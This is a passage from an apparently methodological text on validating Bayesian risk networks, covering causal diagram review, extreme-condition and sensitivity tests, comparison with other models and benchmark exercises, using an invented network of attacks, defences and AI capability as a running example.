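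According to *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022), a causal diagram must include every common cause of any pair of its variables. Reviewers can look for missing ones by asking, for each pair of nodes, what might affect both. A network with 4 nodes has 6 pairs and one with 15 has 105, so reviewers can feasibly check most networks that experts build by hand. In Agincourt, the second panel's comments suggested that attitudes might be a common cause of farming, foraging and claiming welfare. The network has no node for attitudes because the researchers used only variables that the survey measured.

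If builders cannot measure C, they can draw an arrow from A to F instead. With the probability of failing defences set to 19% after an attack and 9.7% otherwise, this network gives the same yearly risk of 0.37%, so it works for forecasting. It does not work for planning, because the arrow means that attacks weaken the defences. If officials staged an attack on a random date, this network would predict a 19% chance of failure, while the network with C would correctly predict 10%.

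### Reversed arrows and feedback loops

A validator cannot always tell which way an arrow should point by asking about independence. If we reverse the arrow from C to A, the invented network implies the same independences, but it also implies that deterring attackers would hold back AI capability. To catch this error, the validator has to ask about timing or intervention, for example whether AI would be less capable if the police had prevented every attack.

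A network's arrows must run from cause to effect if people will use it to choose precautions. The probabilities can be correct without this, but the textbook chapter *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks* recommends it because it gives a simpler network. The chapter also suggests asking experts directly what causes or prevents each state.

The Agincourt networks probably contain a reversed arrow. All three imply that using more wild foods makes a household less food secure, but Eyre and colleagues suspect that hunger drives people to forage. Because the researchers had put food security last in the causal order, neither the experts nor the algorithm could have drawn the arrow from hunger to foraging.

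Sometimes two variables affect each other. Weak defences attract attackers, and attacks prompt defenders to improve. Arrows for both effects would form a loop, which a Bayesian network cannot contain. Wilkerson and Smith met the same problem with food insecurity, because it harms health and illness reduces the income available for food. They describe several ways to handle it. Builders can leave out one of the effects, or divide the network into time steps so that illness this year reduces income next year. Builders can also draw the uncertain link without an arrowhead, which makes a hybrid diagram with its own rules.

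Time steps suit the attack example best, but they need more numbers. If last year's attacks affect this year's defences, the table for F has four rows instead of two. Eyre and colleagues decided against time steps because their food data came from surveys three years apart and the extra questions would have burdened the experts. Builders who leave out an effect should say which way the omission biases the forecast. Ignoring attackers' preference for weak defences makes the invented network's risk estimate too low, while ignoring improvements after an attack makes its forecasts for later years too high.

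### Testing an independence with partial data

Records can sometimes test an independence even when no outcomes have been recorded. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a program that lists a diagram's implications, explains that this requires observations of every variable involved, and that diagrams with fewer arrows generally have more testable implications. Both independences in the invented network involve C, so neither can be tested directly without a measure of AI capability. The rival network without C implies that attacks and weak defences are unrelated, which records of the two could refute.

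A validator can sometimes hold an unmeasured variable constant by comparing cases that share roughly the same value of it. For example, hospitals in the same country and year face roughly the same level of AI capability. Suppose 1,000 of these hospitals test their defences in January, 120 fail, and attackers strike 100 of the 1,000 later that year. If attacks and weak defences are independent given AI capability, about 12 of the attacked hospitals should have failed the test. If 30 of them did, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and attackers are probably choosing weak targets.

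With only 10 attacked hospitals, the same 30% rate would mean 3 failures. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 11% of the time, so a false independence assumption can easily go undetected in a small sample. Someone also has to judge whether evidence from hospitals applies to defences against a global catastrophe.

A failed test of this kind shows where the diagram conflicts with the data. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) emphasises this advantage over a single score for the whole model. The data may still not show which way a new arrow should point. In *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, Ankan and Textor (2025) use independence tests to find missing or unnecessary arrows, then have an expert choose the direction of any new ones. In simulations, this method outperformed learning from data alone once the expert was right in at least two cases out of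 three.

In a large network, some independence tests will fail even if the diagram is right. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, argue that the number of failures means little without a baseline, because the tests' false-alarm rate is unknown in practice. They create a baseline by shuffling the variables' names in the diagram many times. If few of the shuffled diagrams fit the data as well as the original, the original is better than random. A widely accepted diagram of what determines a car's fuel consumption failed half its tests but was still clearly better than random.

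This baseline does not work for very small networks. The invented network's four names can be arranged in 24 ways, and 2 of these imply the same independences because swapping A and F does not change them. Even a perfect diagram would therefore tie with 8% of the arrangements and could not pass at the usual 5% level.

When data are very scarce, a single unusual event may be enough to reject a diagram. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, start from the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a diagram of a computer system attributes an outage to heavy traffic. The traffic was at a level reached on one day in 20, but the outage was of a severity reached on one day in 10,000. If the diagram is right, the probability of such a jump is typically at most about 20 / 10,000, or 0.002. If the analysts checked five variables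 and this was the largest jump, the p-value is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵ ≈ 0.01

The test needs records of normal operation to establish how rare each value is. Analysts must also know where the disturbance began, or at least the maximum number of places where it could have begun. The variables must be continuous, and this simple version allows only one route between any two of them. The invented network meets neither of these last two conditions, because its nodes are true or false and two routes connect C to H. The test could still suit parts of a more detailed network, such as the links between the volume of attacks, the load on defenders and the length of outages. But Orchard and colleagues assume that analysts did not select the event for being anomalous, and people usually investigate the incidents that looked strange.

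## Running the network under extreme inputs and changed assumptions

Validators can check a network's parts by reviewing its diagram and tables. Running the network can also reveal faults in how those parts combine, if they choose conditions where people already know roughly what the answer should be.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, sorts tests of simulation models into three classes:

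- Direct structure tests compare each equation with what people know about the system, without running the model.
- Structure-oriented behaviour tests run the model under conditions that should expose faults in its structure.
- Behaviour pattern tests run the model normally and compare the results with past records, such as the length and height of business cycles.

He recommends doing them in that order. A modeller who finds a fault in either of the first two classes should repair the structure, not adjust numbers until the output looks right.

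Barlas wants structure-oriented behaviour tests because the other two classes of test have opposite weaknesses. Direct structure tests examine what matters most, but they are informal and hard to communicate. Behaviour pattern tests give clear numbers, but a model with the wrong structure can pass them. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, points out that modellers can fit any set of data as closely as they like, and he considers a good fit to history necessary but far from sufficient. A structure-oriented behaviour test gives a definite result that is also evidence about the structure. It also doesn't need a record of past catastrophes, which is an advantage when the network is about catastrophes.

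The best-known of these tests is the extreme-condition test, in which the modeller sets an input to a limiting value and checks the output. In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* (1989), Barlas credits it to Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, and Peter Senge, who published a list of tests in 1980. The test is useful because people can predict the effects of extreme conditions more easily than those of normal ones. For example, it is easier to predict what happens at an airport when no passengers arrive than when the usual number do.

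### Three flawed models of an epidemic

In the same paper, Barlas tried three structure-oriented tests on models he had deliberately built wrong. He first wrote a simulation of an imaginary disease and treated it as the real world. People in the simulation catch the disease, recover with temporary immunity and then become susceptible again, so epidemics return about every 32 months. The population also grows, which makes the epidemics larger over time.

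His first model of this world replaced population growth through births with a constant inflow of 23 people a month. The second assumed permanent immunity, which removes the real cause of the recurring epidemics. He then adjusted its birth rate and other numbers until epidemics recurred. The third contained many small simplifications, such as merging two groups of patients. All three matched the normal course of the epidemics well enough to pass standard comparisons.

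For the extreme-condition test, Barlas made recovery so slow that effectively nobody recovered. In the imaginary world, the number of sick people rose sharply and then fell steadily, because the sick had no children and gradually died. None of the models reproduced the fall. The second model kept producing its usual cycles, because they hardly depend on recovery when immunity is permanent.

A behaviour sensitivity test checks whether the model is sensitive to the same things as the system. Halving fertility in the imaginary world only slowed the growth of the epidemics, but in the second model it also lengthened the time between epidemics from 35 to 60 months. A modified-behaviour test compares the model with a changed version of the system, such as the same world without population growth.

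| Flaw in the model | Normal behaviour | Extreme condition | Behaviour sensitivity | Modified behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant inflow instead of births | Matches | Fails | Passes | Slight mismatch |
| Permanent immunity | Matches | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Many small simplifications | Matches | Fails | Fails | Passes, with minor problems |

The experiments show that an extreme-condition test can expose serious flaws hidden by a good fit, but not how often it would do so in practice. Barlas chose the condition knowing what the flaws were, and he did not run the test on a sound model to check for false alarms. He also knew the right answer because he had written the imaginary world himself. Other modellers would have to predict the fall in the number of sick people, which means remembering that the sick have no children. Someone who forgot about births when building the model could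 easily forget them again when predicting.

### Testing a network step by step

A Bayesian network usually produces probabilities rather than a pattern over time, so its "behaviour" is the probability it gives one node when others are set to particular states. A direct test involves only a node and its parents, so the validator can do it by reading the node's conditional probability table. For an indirect test, the validator sets the states of nodes anywhere in the network, uses software to update the rest and checks the outcome node.

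Both direct and indirect tests are needed. If the modeller of the invented network swapped the two rows for failing defences, defences would fail 5% of the time when AI is dangerous and 30% of the time when it is not. The yearly risk of catastrophe would drop only from 0.37% to 0.32%. The network would still pass an indirect test of whether dangerous AI raises the risk, because the risk would be 0.35% with dangerous AI and 0.31% without it. A direct test on C and F would find the mistake.

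The validator first has an expert write down the expected result for each condition, with a range and a reason, before anyone runs the network. This order matters because people can usually think of a reason for a result once they have seen it.

Next, the validator sets each input to its limits one at a time, then sets several together, because some errors show up only in combination. If the modeller typed 0.10 instead of 0.01 for the probability of catastrophe when the defences hold, setting A to true would give an 18% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%, and few experts could say which was right. Setting F to false as well would give 10%, which would surprise an expert who expected a figure near zero. A larger network has too many combinations to test, so the expert has to choose the ones whose results are easiest to predict.

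The validator then compares the results with the written answers and traces each mismatch back from the outcome, one node at a time. If a node's table gives the wrong probability for its parents' states, the fault is in that table. If every table looks reasonable but the result is wrong, an arrow may be missing. For instance, an expert who expects a successful attack to do more damage when AI is dangerous would trace the mismatch to the missing arrow from C to H.

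Sometimes a model fails a test because the expectation is wrong. *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models* (2005) describes tests of a model of pressure inside the skull after a brain injury. Wakeland and Hoarfrost expected the pressure and the volume of blood in the veins to move in opposite directions, but both rose when they increased the resistance to outflow. They realised this made sense, because less blood was leaving, and corrected their expectation instead of the model. Such corrections belong in the review log, since otherwise a validator could explain away any failure.

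### Two networks that pass the same tests

Comparing the original invented network with its rival shows how much evidence a pass provides. The rival omits C and treats attacks and weak defences as independent. The comparison assumes that H covers only catastrophes caused by an attack, so the zero in its table is correct. The first three conditions set the states of nodes, and the next two change the table for F so that the defences always or never fail.

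| Condition | Expected probability of catastrophe | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, defences fail | At least 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Attack, defences hold | Under 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Defences always fail | No more than the 3.6% chance of an attack | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Defences never fail | Close to 0 | 0.036% | 0.036% |
| Normal conditions | Unknown | 0.37% | 0.21% |

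Both networks pass every test, although their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.7. The difference between the forecasts is:

0.49 × [P(A and F) − P(A) × P(F)] = 0.49 × (0.0068 − 0.0036) = 0.0016

Here 0.49 is how much the failure of the defences adds to the probability of catastrophe after an attack. The bracketed term is how much more often attacks and weak defences occur together than they would by chance. It is zero if the defences always fail or never fail, so these tests remove the difference between the networks. In the first three conditions, the answer can be read directly from the table for H, which is the same in both networks.

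The networks disagree in less extreme conditions. If an attack has begun and the state of the defences is unknown, one gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other 6%, but nobody knows the right answer. Passing the extreme-condition tests rules out gross errors, such as a network in which an attack lowers the risk, but it doesn't make 0.37% any more credible than 0.21%.

The expected answers also vary in quality. The answer of zero follows from the definition of H, but "at least 10%" is a judgment about an event that has never happened, and it is loose enough that a network that gave 90% would also have passed.

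### Tests of direction and sensitivity

A directional test requires less knowledge because the expert says only whether a probability should rise or fall when something else changes. The test therefore also works under normal conditions. It can distinguish the two networks because, if the expert expects news of an attack to make failing defences more likely, only the network with C passes. The result is only as reliable as the expert's expectation, and a network will pass some directional tests by luck.

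Behaviour sensitivity tests also consider the size of a change. The validator has to find the inputs that most affect the network's results, then ask whether they matter as much in reality.

The mathematics of Bayesian networks makes the first half of this easy. Leonelli, Görgen and Smith (2015), in *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond*, build on the fact that the formula for an outcome's probability never multiplies a table entry by itself. If one entry changes and the other tables stay the same, the probability of the outcome therefore moves along a straight line. For example, let f be the probability that defences fail when AI is dangerous:

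P(H) = 0.00075 + 0.0098 × f

Running the network with f = 0 and f = 1 gives 0.08% and 1.06%, which determine the whole line. In a row with more than two states, the other entries must also change so that the row still sums to one. Leonelli and colleagues prove that, by several standard measures, changing them in proportion disturbs the network least. In a network with time steps, the result may not follow a straight line, because the network may use the same entry at every step.

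If H covers catastrophes of every kind, the zero for years without an attack matters far more than any other entry in the invented network. Raising it to 0.01 would increase the yearly risk by 0.96 percentage points, from 0.37% to 1.33%, while adding 0.01 to any other entry would increase the risk by at most 0.03 points. The real risk would probably be just as sensitive, because most years have no attack and even a small chance of a catastrophic accident would apply to all of them. The network therefore passes the behaviour sensitivity test for this entry, even though the zero itself is doubtful.

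If the expert thinks the world would respond much less than the network does, the table may exaggerate an effect or the diagram may omit something that dampens it, such as a backup defence. If the network does not respond to a change that would have an effect in the world, an arrow may be missing or a node's states may be too coarse.

### Eleven predictions about Ayurvedic medicine

In *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, Rahul and Chowdhury (2026) used directional tests on a network whose probabilities came from a language model. The network has eight variables and estimates whether people in India intend to consult a doctor of Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine, about diabetes. They based the diagram on psychological theories of health behaviour and had Gemini 2.5 Flash play 100 invented customers to estimate the probabilities in every row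 of its probability tables. For each entry, they dropped the highest and lowest 10% of the estimates and averaged the rest. The survey took 8,601 queries and about two hours, and cost about $6.

They took eleven predictions from the same theories. One was that people who feel more able to follow an Ayurvedic regimen are more likely to intend to see an Ayurvedic doctor. This prediction held, because the network's probability of high intention was 28% for people who felt least able and 84% for those who felt most able. Of the eleven predictions, seven held, three failed and one was inconclusive.

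Rahul and Chowdhury call this face validation because it shows only that the network mostly behaves as theory predicts. They did not compare the network with real customers. They generated 100,000 simulated cases but acknowledge that these cannot validate the network, because they were drawn from its own tables. The test also risks criterion contamination, since the language model's training data probably covered the theories used to make the predictions.

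The result is weak even as face validation. Eleven independent coin tosses would match seven or more of the predicted directions 27% of the time, yet Rahul and Chowdhury argue that random probabilities could not have produced this pattern of passes and failures. They also count the failures in the network's favour, as signs that some causes work only in combination, which means the test cannot count against the network.

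The study's published tables contradict some of its verdicts. It reports that a favourable attitude to Ayurveda did not by itself lead to high intention, but in the tables the probability of high intention is about 90% for people with a favourable attitude and 28% for the rest. The study also reports confirming the prediction that people who see more barriers to Ayurvedic treatment will have a less favourable attitude to it, but in the tables the share with a favourable attitude is 17% when barriers are low and 78% when they are high. Recalculating from the tables reverses all five verdicts about attitude. Someone may have swapped the labels of the two attitude states, either in the tables or in the tests.

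A direct extreme-condition test would probably have caught this, because hardly anyone would expect people who see few barriers to a treatment to dislike it most. The researchers had reviewed the tables by hand and found them plausible, but they do not report writing down expected values first.

The study also shows why a directional prediction must specify whether someone observes a variable or changes it. The probability of high intention is 53% overall. Among people who are highly influenced by what others think, it is 43%, which fits the prediction that such people will have lower intention. But if an intervention made everyone highly influenced, the probability in the network would rise to 61%. The two results differ because, in the network, people who feel unable to follow the regimen are both more easily influenced and less likely to want the treatment. A validator who wrote only "more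 influence, lower intention" could record either a pass or a failure, depending on which probability they checked.

### What the tests cost

Few researchers have measured which tests are worth the time. Wakeland and Hoarfrost did so for their model of pressure inside the skull, which had already undergone some testing and was about to be published. They applied twelve recommended tests, recorded or estimated the hours each took, and judged the benefits of each themselves.

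Sensitivity analysis took 37 hours, well over a third of the total. It produced few new insights and no changes to the model, although the researchers thought the results could help give users confidence. Extreme-condition tests took 9 hours and produced several insights, including some about the range of conditions in which the model works. For instance, its behaviour became unreliable if the resistance of the veins fell below 80% of its normal value. Checking whether the model would work for a larger or smaller patient took only 2 hours and showed that the model needed many design changes.

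Wakeland and Hoarfrost rated the ratio of benefit to cost as "very high" for extreme-condition tests and "low" for sensitivity analysis. The first rating is too generous by their own rules. They classed extreme-condition tests as low in cost, which they defined as three hours or less, but the tests took nine hours and should count as medium. They also did much of this work alongside the sensitivity analysis, so the hours for each are hard to separate. They call the study extremely preliminary because it covers one model and relies on their own view of the benefits.

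Sensitivity analysis would take much less work for a Bayesian network. Wakeland and Hoarfrost changed each number by hand and watched five outputs, whereas standard software can calculate the effect of every table entry in a network automatically. Someone must still judge whether the real system is sensitive in the same places. For extreme-condition and directional tests, most of the work falls to the experts, who have to write down answers and investigate failures. A validator with one afternoon of an expert's time should have the software rank the table entries beforehand and use the afternoon for these judgments.

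## Comparing the network with other models and other teams

The extreme-condition tests could not distinguish the invented network from the rival that lacks C. The validator can also compare the network with somebody else's model in ordinary conditions, where nobody knows the right answer. The other model may also be wrong, so the value of the comparison depends on how the validator chose that model and where its builders got their information.

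### Choosing what to compare

Suppose the validator of the invented network finds three models to compare it with. An insurer's network of attacks on power grids has a matching section on defences, so the validator can use it to test concurrent validity. The validator can also use a model of terrorist attacks on chemical plants to test convergent validity, and a model of earthquake damage to test discriminant validity.

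The validator should finalize this list before seeing any results, and decide what will count as agreement, such as probabilities within a factor of two. Otherwise, agreement can easily arise by luck. If a bad network has a 20% chance of agreeing with any one unrelated model, its chance of agreeing with at least one of five such models is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

The validator also writes down which features the models should share and which they should not. The model of attacks on chemical plants should include attackers' preference for weak targets. The earthquake model should have no such link, because weak buildings do not make an earthquake more likely. The discriminant test can therefore catch the rival network without C, which would fail because it treats attacks as unrelated to weak defences, just as the earthquake model treats earthquakes as unrelated to weak buildings.

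### Matching the sections

The validator pairs nodes by their definitions, because two nodes called "attack" may cover different events, and then matches their states. Suppose that, when AI is dangerous, the defences in the insurer's network hold with probability 0.65, partly fail with probability 0.23 and fail completely with probability 0.12. The invented network has only one probability of failure, 0.30. If partial failures count as failures, the insurer's figure is 0.35 and the two networks roughly agree. If they do not, the insurer's figure is 0.12 and the invented network's is two and a half times as high. The validator therefore has to decide whether partial failures count before looking at the numbers.

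Once the states match, the validator lists the arrows that appear in only one network, then compares the tables row by row. Comparing overall probabilities instead can mislead. If the insurer's table for failing defences were identical to the expert's, but the insurer gave C a probability of 0.60, the overall chance of failure would be 20% in the insurer's network and 10% in the invented one. That gap would come from the different estimates of AI capability, even though the estimates for defences were the same.

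To find out whether a difference matters, the validator can copy the other network's numbers into the original and rerun it. The yearly risk of catastrophe rises from 0.37% to 0.42% with the insurer's 0.35, and falls to 0.19% with 0.12.

Each difference needs an explanation. The models may cover different systems, define a state differently or rely on different evidence, or one of them may contain a mistake. Two networks can also disagree, even if their experts agree, because they use different rules to turn the experts' answers into probability tables. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, describe a review of techniques that twelve teams used to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Five teams used Bayesian networks, and each calculated the nodes' probabilities differently. The reviewers, Graydon and Holloway, found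 that each of the twelve techniques gave an implausible answer in at least one case.

If no explanation fits, the difference should stay in the validation report as an open question. If the builders adjust their network until it matches the other model, that model becomes one of the network's sources, and later agreement between the two is no longer evidence for the network.

### Hiding the network among altered copies

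If no suitable comparison models exist, the validator can make some by altering the network. Pitchforth and Mengersen adapted this method, the simulation Turing test, from system dynamics.

The validator prepares, say, four copies of the network, each with one important change that a sensible person might have made. For the invented network, one copy could omit C, another could add an arrow from C to H, a third could make attacks equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous, and a fourth could give weak defences no effect on the outcome. All five versions need the same layout, so that experts can identify the original only by its content. Experts who have never seen the network then work alone to choose the version they think best describes the world, and write down why.

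An expert who guesses has a one-in-five chance of choosing the original. If six experts all guess, at least three will be right 10% of the time and at least four will be right 1.7% of the time. Four correct choices are therefore reasonable evidence that the experts recognise the original as the best account, provided they chose independently.

The wrong choices are also useful. If three experts prefer the copy with an arrow from C to H, the builders have a specific reason to reconsider that arrow. If nobody chooses the copy in which weak defences have no effect, the builders learn very little, because hardly anyone would believe that copy.

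Where records of an intermediate node exist, the validator can test the network's output in a similar way, by mixing real attacks with attacks the network generated and asking experts to tell them apart. This works only for a fairly detailed network. A case from the invented network is just four "true" or "false" answers, so experts would struggle to spot the generated ones however bad the network was.

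### What agreement is worth

How much agreement between two models of the same risk should raise our confidence in them depends on how often they would agree if both were unsound. In an invented example, two sound models agree with probability 0.9. Two unsound models agree with probability 0.8 if they share their sources, because they then contain the same mistakes, and with probability 0.2 if they do not. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the models are either both sound or both unsound.

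| | Shared sources | Separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement favours soundness by | 0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 1.1 to 1 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 to 1 |
| An undecided person's confidence after agreement | 53% | 82% |
| Disagreement favours unsoundness by | 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 to 1 | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 to 1 |
| An undecided person's confidence after disagreement | 33% | 11% |

Agreement between models with shared sources provides almost no evidence. It would take 13 such agreements to match one between models with separate sources, even if each added new evidence, and models with the same sources would not add new evidence each time. Disagreement is more informative than agreement in both columns, so a comparison with a closely related model is still worth making in case the two disagree.

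Validators often do not know whether two models share sources. If there is a one-half chance that they do, unsound models agree with probability 0.5, and agreement favours soundness by 1.8 to 1. Reading both models' references could change that ratio to 1.1 to 1 if the sources are shared, or 4.5 to 1 if they are not, so an afternoon spent reading them may be more useful than another comparison.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

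In a benchmark exercise, several teams analyse one installation and the organisers compare the results. Eleven teams from several European countries did this for a hazardous plant between 1988 and 1990. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the teams' results differed greatly, but that the exercise could not examine the causes in enough detail.

A second European exercise ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those causes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed a plant that stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. The teams had the same documents, visited the site once and could ask its staff questions. Six of them estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. The organisers then found that some teams had made different assumptions about basic facts,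 such as the length of a pipe, so they specified those facts and asked for new estimates.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | After the organisers fixed basic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of a ship's unloading connection | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of a truck's unloading connection | 25,000 | 14,000 |
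| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams' estimates for the 10-inch pipe differed mostly because they had assumed different facts about it. Some considered 10 metres of pipe and others 900, and one assumed it was in use 8,000 hours a year while another assumed 20. Once they agreed on these facts, their estimates were close. For other accidents, the teams chose different databases, took different figures from the same database, or disagreed about which causes of failure to include. Lauridsen and colleagues write that the remaining differences were mostly within a factor of 100, except for the truck connection. Their own figures show differences larger than that for four of the 11 accidents, and the gap between estimates for the truck's tank grew.

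One team's estimate caused most of the disagreement about the truck connection. The team divided the accident into four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moves by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Data existed only for the broken arm, so the team guessed the other three, and its guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic, but the comparison cannot show which teams were right. This team may have guessed badly, or the others may have left out causes that matter. If they did, a validator who discarded the outlier could be discarding the most complete model.

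The teams also meant different things by a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some assumed that all the ammonia would escape into the air at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold it, and one that 40% of the roof would break. This is the same problem of unclear states, and Lauridsen and colleagues think such definitions and assumptions are probably the most important source of uncertainty.

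These differences would affect decisions. For a rupture of a pressurised tank, a planner keeping housing out of the lethal zone would draw its edge at 570 metres using one team's results and at 3,800 metres using another's. The decision can stay the same despite large differences if the risk is far enough from the limit. The organisers had invented a dense population around the plant, and the six teams' estimates of how many people an accident would affect at a frequency of once in 100,000 years ranged from 20 to 2,000. The limit was 10, so all six teams found the risk too high.

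The exercise also gives some support to the ranking claim. Six of the seven teams put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and four of those six put the ship's unloading connection first. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require and reached nearly the opposite order, with the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's connection among the least likely. Counting failures ignores how likely each one is, so the six teams' ranking is more credible. Still, they agreed partly because they shared a general method.

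Any one team's error range also would not have shown how far apart the teams' estimates were. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an early exercise on system reliability in which individual teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread of estimates between teams. So if only one team has built a network, the network's stated uncertainty is probably too small.

Common guidance can make results agree. *Benchmark risk analysis models* compared five sets of tools in the Netherlands, where analysts rely on official handbooks known as the coloured books. Most results were within a factor of ten of one another. The tools differed little for events that the handbooks covered and more where methods were less established. This agreement helps a regulator who wants to treat similar plants alike. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because if a failure rate in a handbook is wrong, everyone who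 uses it will make the same error.

Benchmark exercises can also test reviewers. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007), in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, describe a third European exercise, in which teams from national authorities independently reviewed one existing analysis of a Hungarian plant. A validator could likewise ask two panels to review a Bayesian network without communicating, and if they found different faults, the validator would know that each panel had missed some.

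### Three checks on the risk barometer

*Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) uses a benchmark and two other checks to examine the risk barometer, a method for updating the estimated risk at an oil or gas installation as the condition of its safety barriers changes. The case study concerned a pipe that carries oil up to a floating production vessel. Sand in the oil can wear away the pipe, and barriers such as filters, sand detectors and chemicals that slow corrosion are meant to prevent leaks.

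| Check | What the researchers did | What they found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality check | Searched accident databases and published reports | Corrosion and erosion often cause leaks, and sand caused a gas leak on a Norwegian platform in 2013 | They kept only results relevant to the scenario they had already chosen |
| Benchmark | Compared the barometer with another method, TEC2O, over 25 simulated years | The two results mostly rose and fell together | The methods shared inputs and a developer |
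| Peer review | Examined the objectives, hazards, barriers, model, numbers and risk index | The method was suitable but needed further refinement | The researchers took the part of the reviewers themselves |

The reality check shows that the scenario is realistic. It could not easily have revealed other scenarios that the barometer missed, because the researchers would have filtered out accidents with unrelated causes. A better check would start with every leak from similar installations and count how many the barometer could represent.

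The models that agree in the benchmark are clearly not independent. The researchers simulated the installation's history with 87 items and derived similar indicators from them for both methods. Both methods convert indicators to scores and calculate a weighted sum. Many of the simulated items followed wave-like curves, so it is unsurprising that both results did too. Nicola Paltrinieri also co-wrote both the barometer's handbook and the paper on TEC2O. In terms of the earlier calculation, this agreement is probably worth nearer 1.1 to 1 than 4.5 to 1.

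The study acknowledges that a benchmark "can rebut but not confirm the accuracy claim", yet its conclusion treats the "excellent conformity" of the two methods as validation of the barometer's indicators. It also calls the barometer the more cautious method because the barometer flagged higher levels of risk. Because the installation was simulated, there were no real leaks to show whether that caution was justified.

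The peer review had some outside input, since experts from an oil company had earlier commented on the scenarios and barriers. But the researchers could not collect feedback on the part of the model that serves the barometer's main purpose, updating the risk. The three checks are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the same researchers chose the scenario, simulated the data and judged the results.

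### When everyone has read the same papers

The hardest case is a network for which no data-driven comparison exists and all the available experts rely on the same literature. Adding more experts then helps very little. If the errors of n equally good experts have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

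With nine experts and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 9 / 7.4, or about 1.2. At that correlation, it could not exceed 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, even with thousands of experts.

Methods for combining opinions can hide this problem. Pasman and Rogers give an example from Dempster–Shafer theory, in which experts state how strongly their evidence supports a claim and may leave the rest of their belief unassigned. One expert gives 75% support to the claim that an accident is possible, and another gives 30%. If the experts are independent, the combined support is 1 − 0.25 × 0.70, or about 83%. If the second expert merely read the first one's report, the support should stay at 75%.

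To try to make the comparison more independent, the validator could have two teams build networks from different evidence, one using only records of past attacks and the other using only exercises in which people test defences. A team could also estimate the yearly risk another way, such as from the frequency of comparable disasters, and compare it with the network's total. A language model's estimates are a doubtful substitute, because the model was probably trained on the same papers the experts learned from.

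Whichever approach they take, the teams should record a source for every arrow and probability. Suppose two teams agree on all nine of the invented network's probabilities, but both took six of them from the same paper. Only the other three are evidence of agreement between the teams. Matching values for the six are evidence that both teams copied the paper correctly, so the validator should go back to the paper and examine the method behind them.

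Disagreement between teams is informative even when their sources overlap. If teams that read the same sources produce forecasts that differ by a factor of 30, they have interpreted the evidence differently, and any errors in the evidence add further uncertainty. A factor of 30 would then be a reasonable minimum for the reported uncertainty, however narrow each team's own range is.

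## Testing predictions when the outcome itself is too rare

Comparing a network with other models sets one group's judgments against another's. Comparing its forecasts with actual events would be a better test, but when the network forecasts a catastrophe, there may be no past cases to use. Researchers can instead check the probabilities it implies for more common events, such as attacks and failures of defences. They can also test the experts who built it on questions whose answers someone else already knows. Both checks can provide indirect evidence about the forecast of catastrophe.

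### Scoring forecasts when the outcomes are known

*Metrics for evaluating performance and uncertainty of Bayesian network models* (Marcot, 2012) presents a set of measures and applies them to three models of wildlife populations. Some of the measures, such as the number of probabilities in a network or the spread of its forecasts, need no outcome data. These describe the network but don't test it, since a narrow forecast can still be wrong. The measures of predictive performance need cases with recorded outcomes.

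The simplest of these is a confusion table, which counts how often each predicted state occurred with each actual state. For rare events, the share of correct predictions is a poor summary of the table. If the invented network is right, someone who predicts "no catastrophe" every year will be correct 99.6% of the time. The true skill statistic, also on Marcot's list, adds the share of events predicted correctly to the share of non-events predicted correctly, then subtracts one, so the same person would score 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

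Confusion tables require yes-or-no predictions, whereas scoring rules use the probabilities. The Brier score, which Eyre and colleagues used for food insecurity, is the average squared error. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both scores, and both are proper, which means, as LessWrong's *Scoring rule* explains, that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

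Suppose the defences fail in two of ten observed attacks. The probability of failure once an attack has begun is 18.9% in the invented network and 10% in its rival without C.

| | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (2 × 0.811² + 8 × 0.189²) / 10 = 0.160 | (2 × 0.9² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.170 |
| Logarithmic score | −(2 ln 0.189 + 8 ln 0.811) / 10 = 0.501 | −(2 ln 0.1 + 8 ln 0.9) / 10 = 0.545 |

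Both scores favour the network with C, but only slightly. Multiplying the difference in logarithmic score by the number of cases gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the ratio here is e^(10 × 0.044), or about 1.6.

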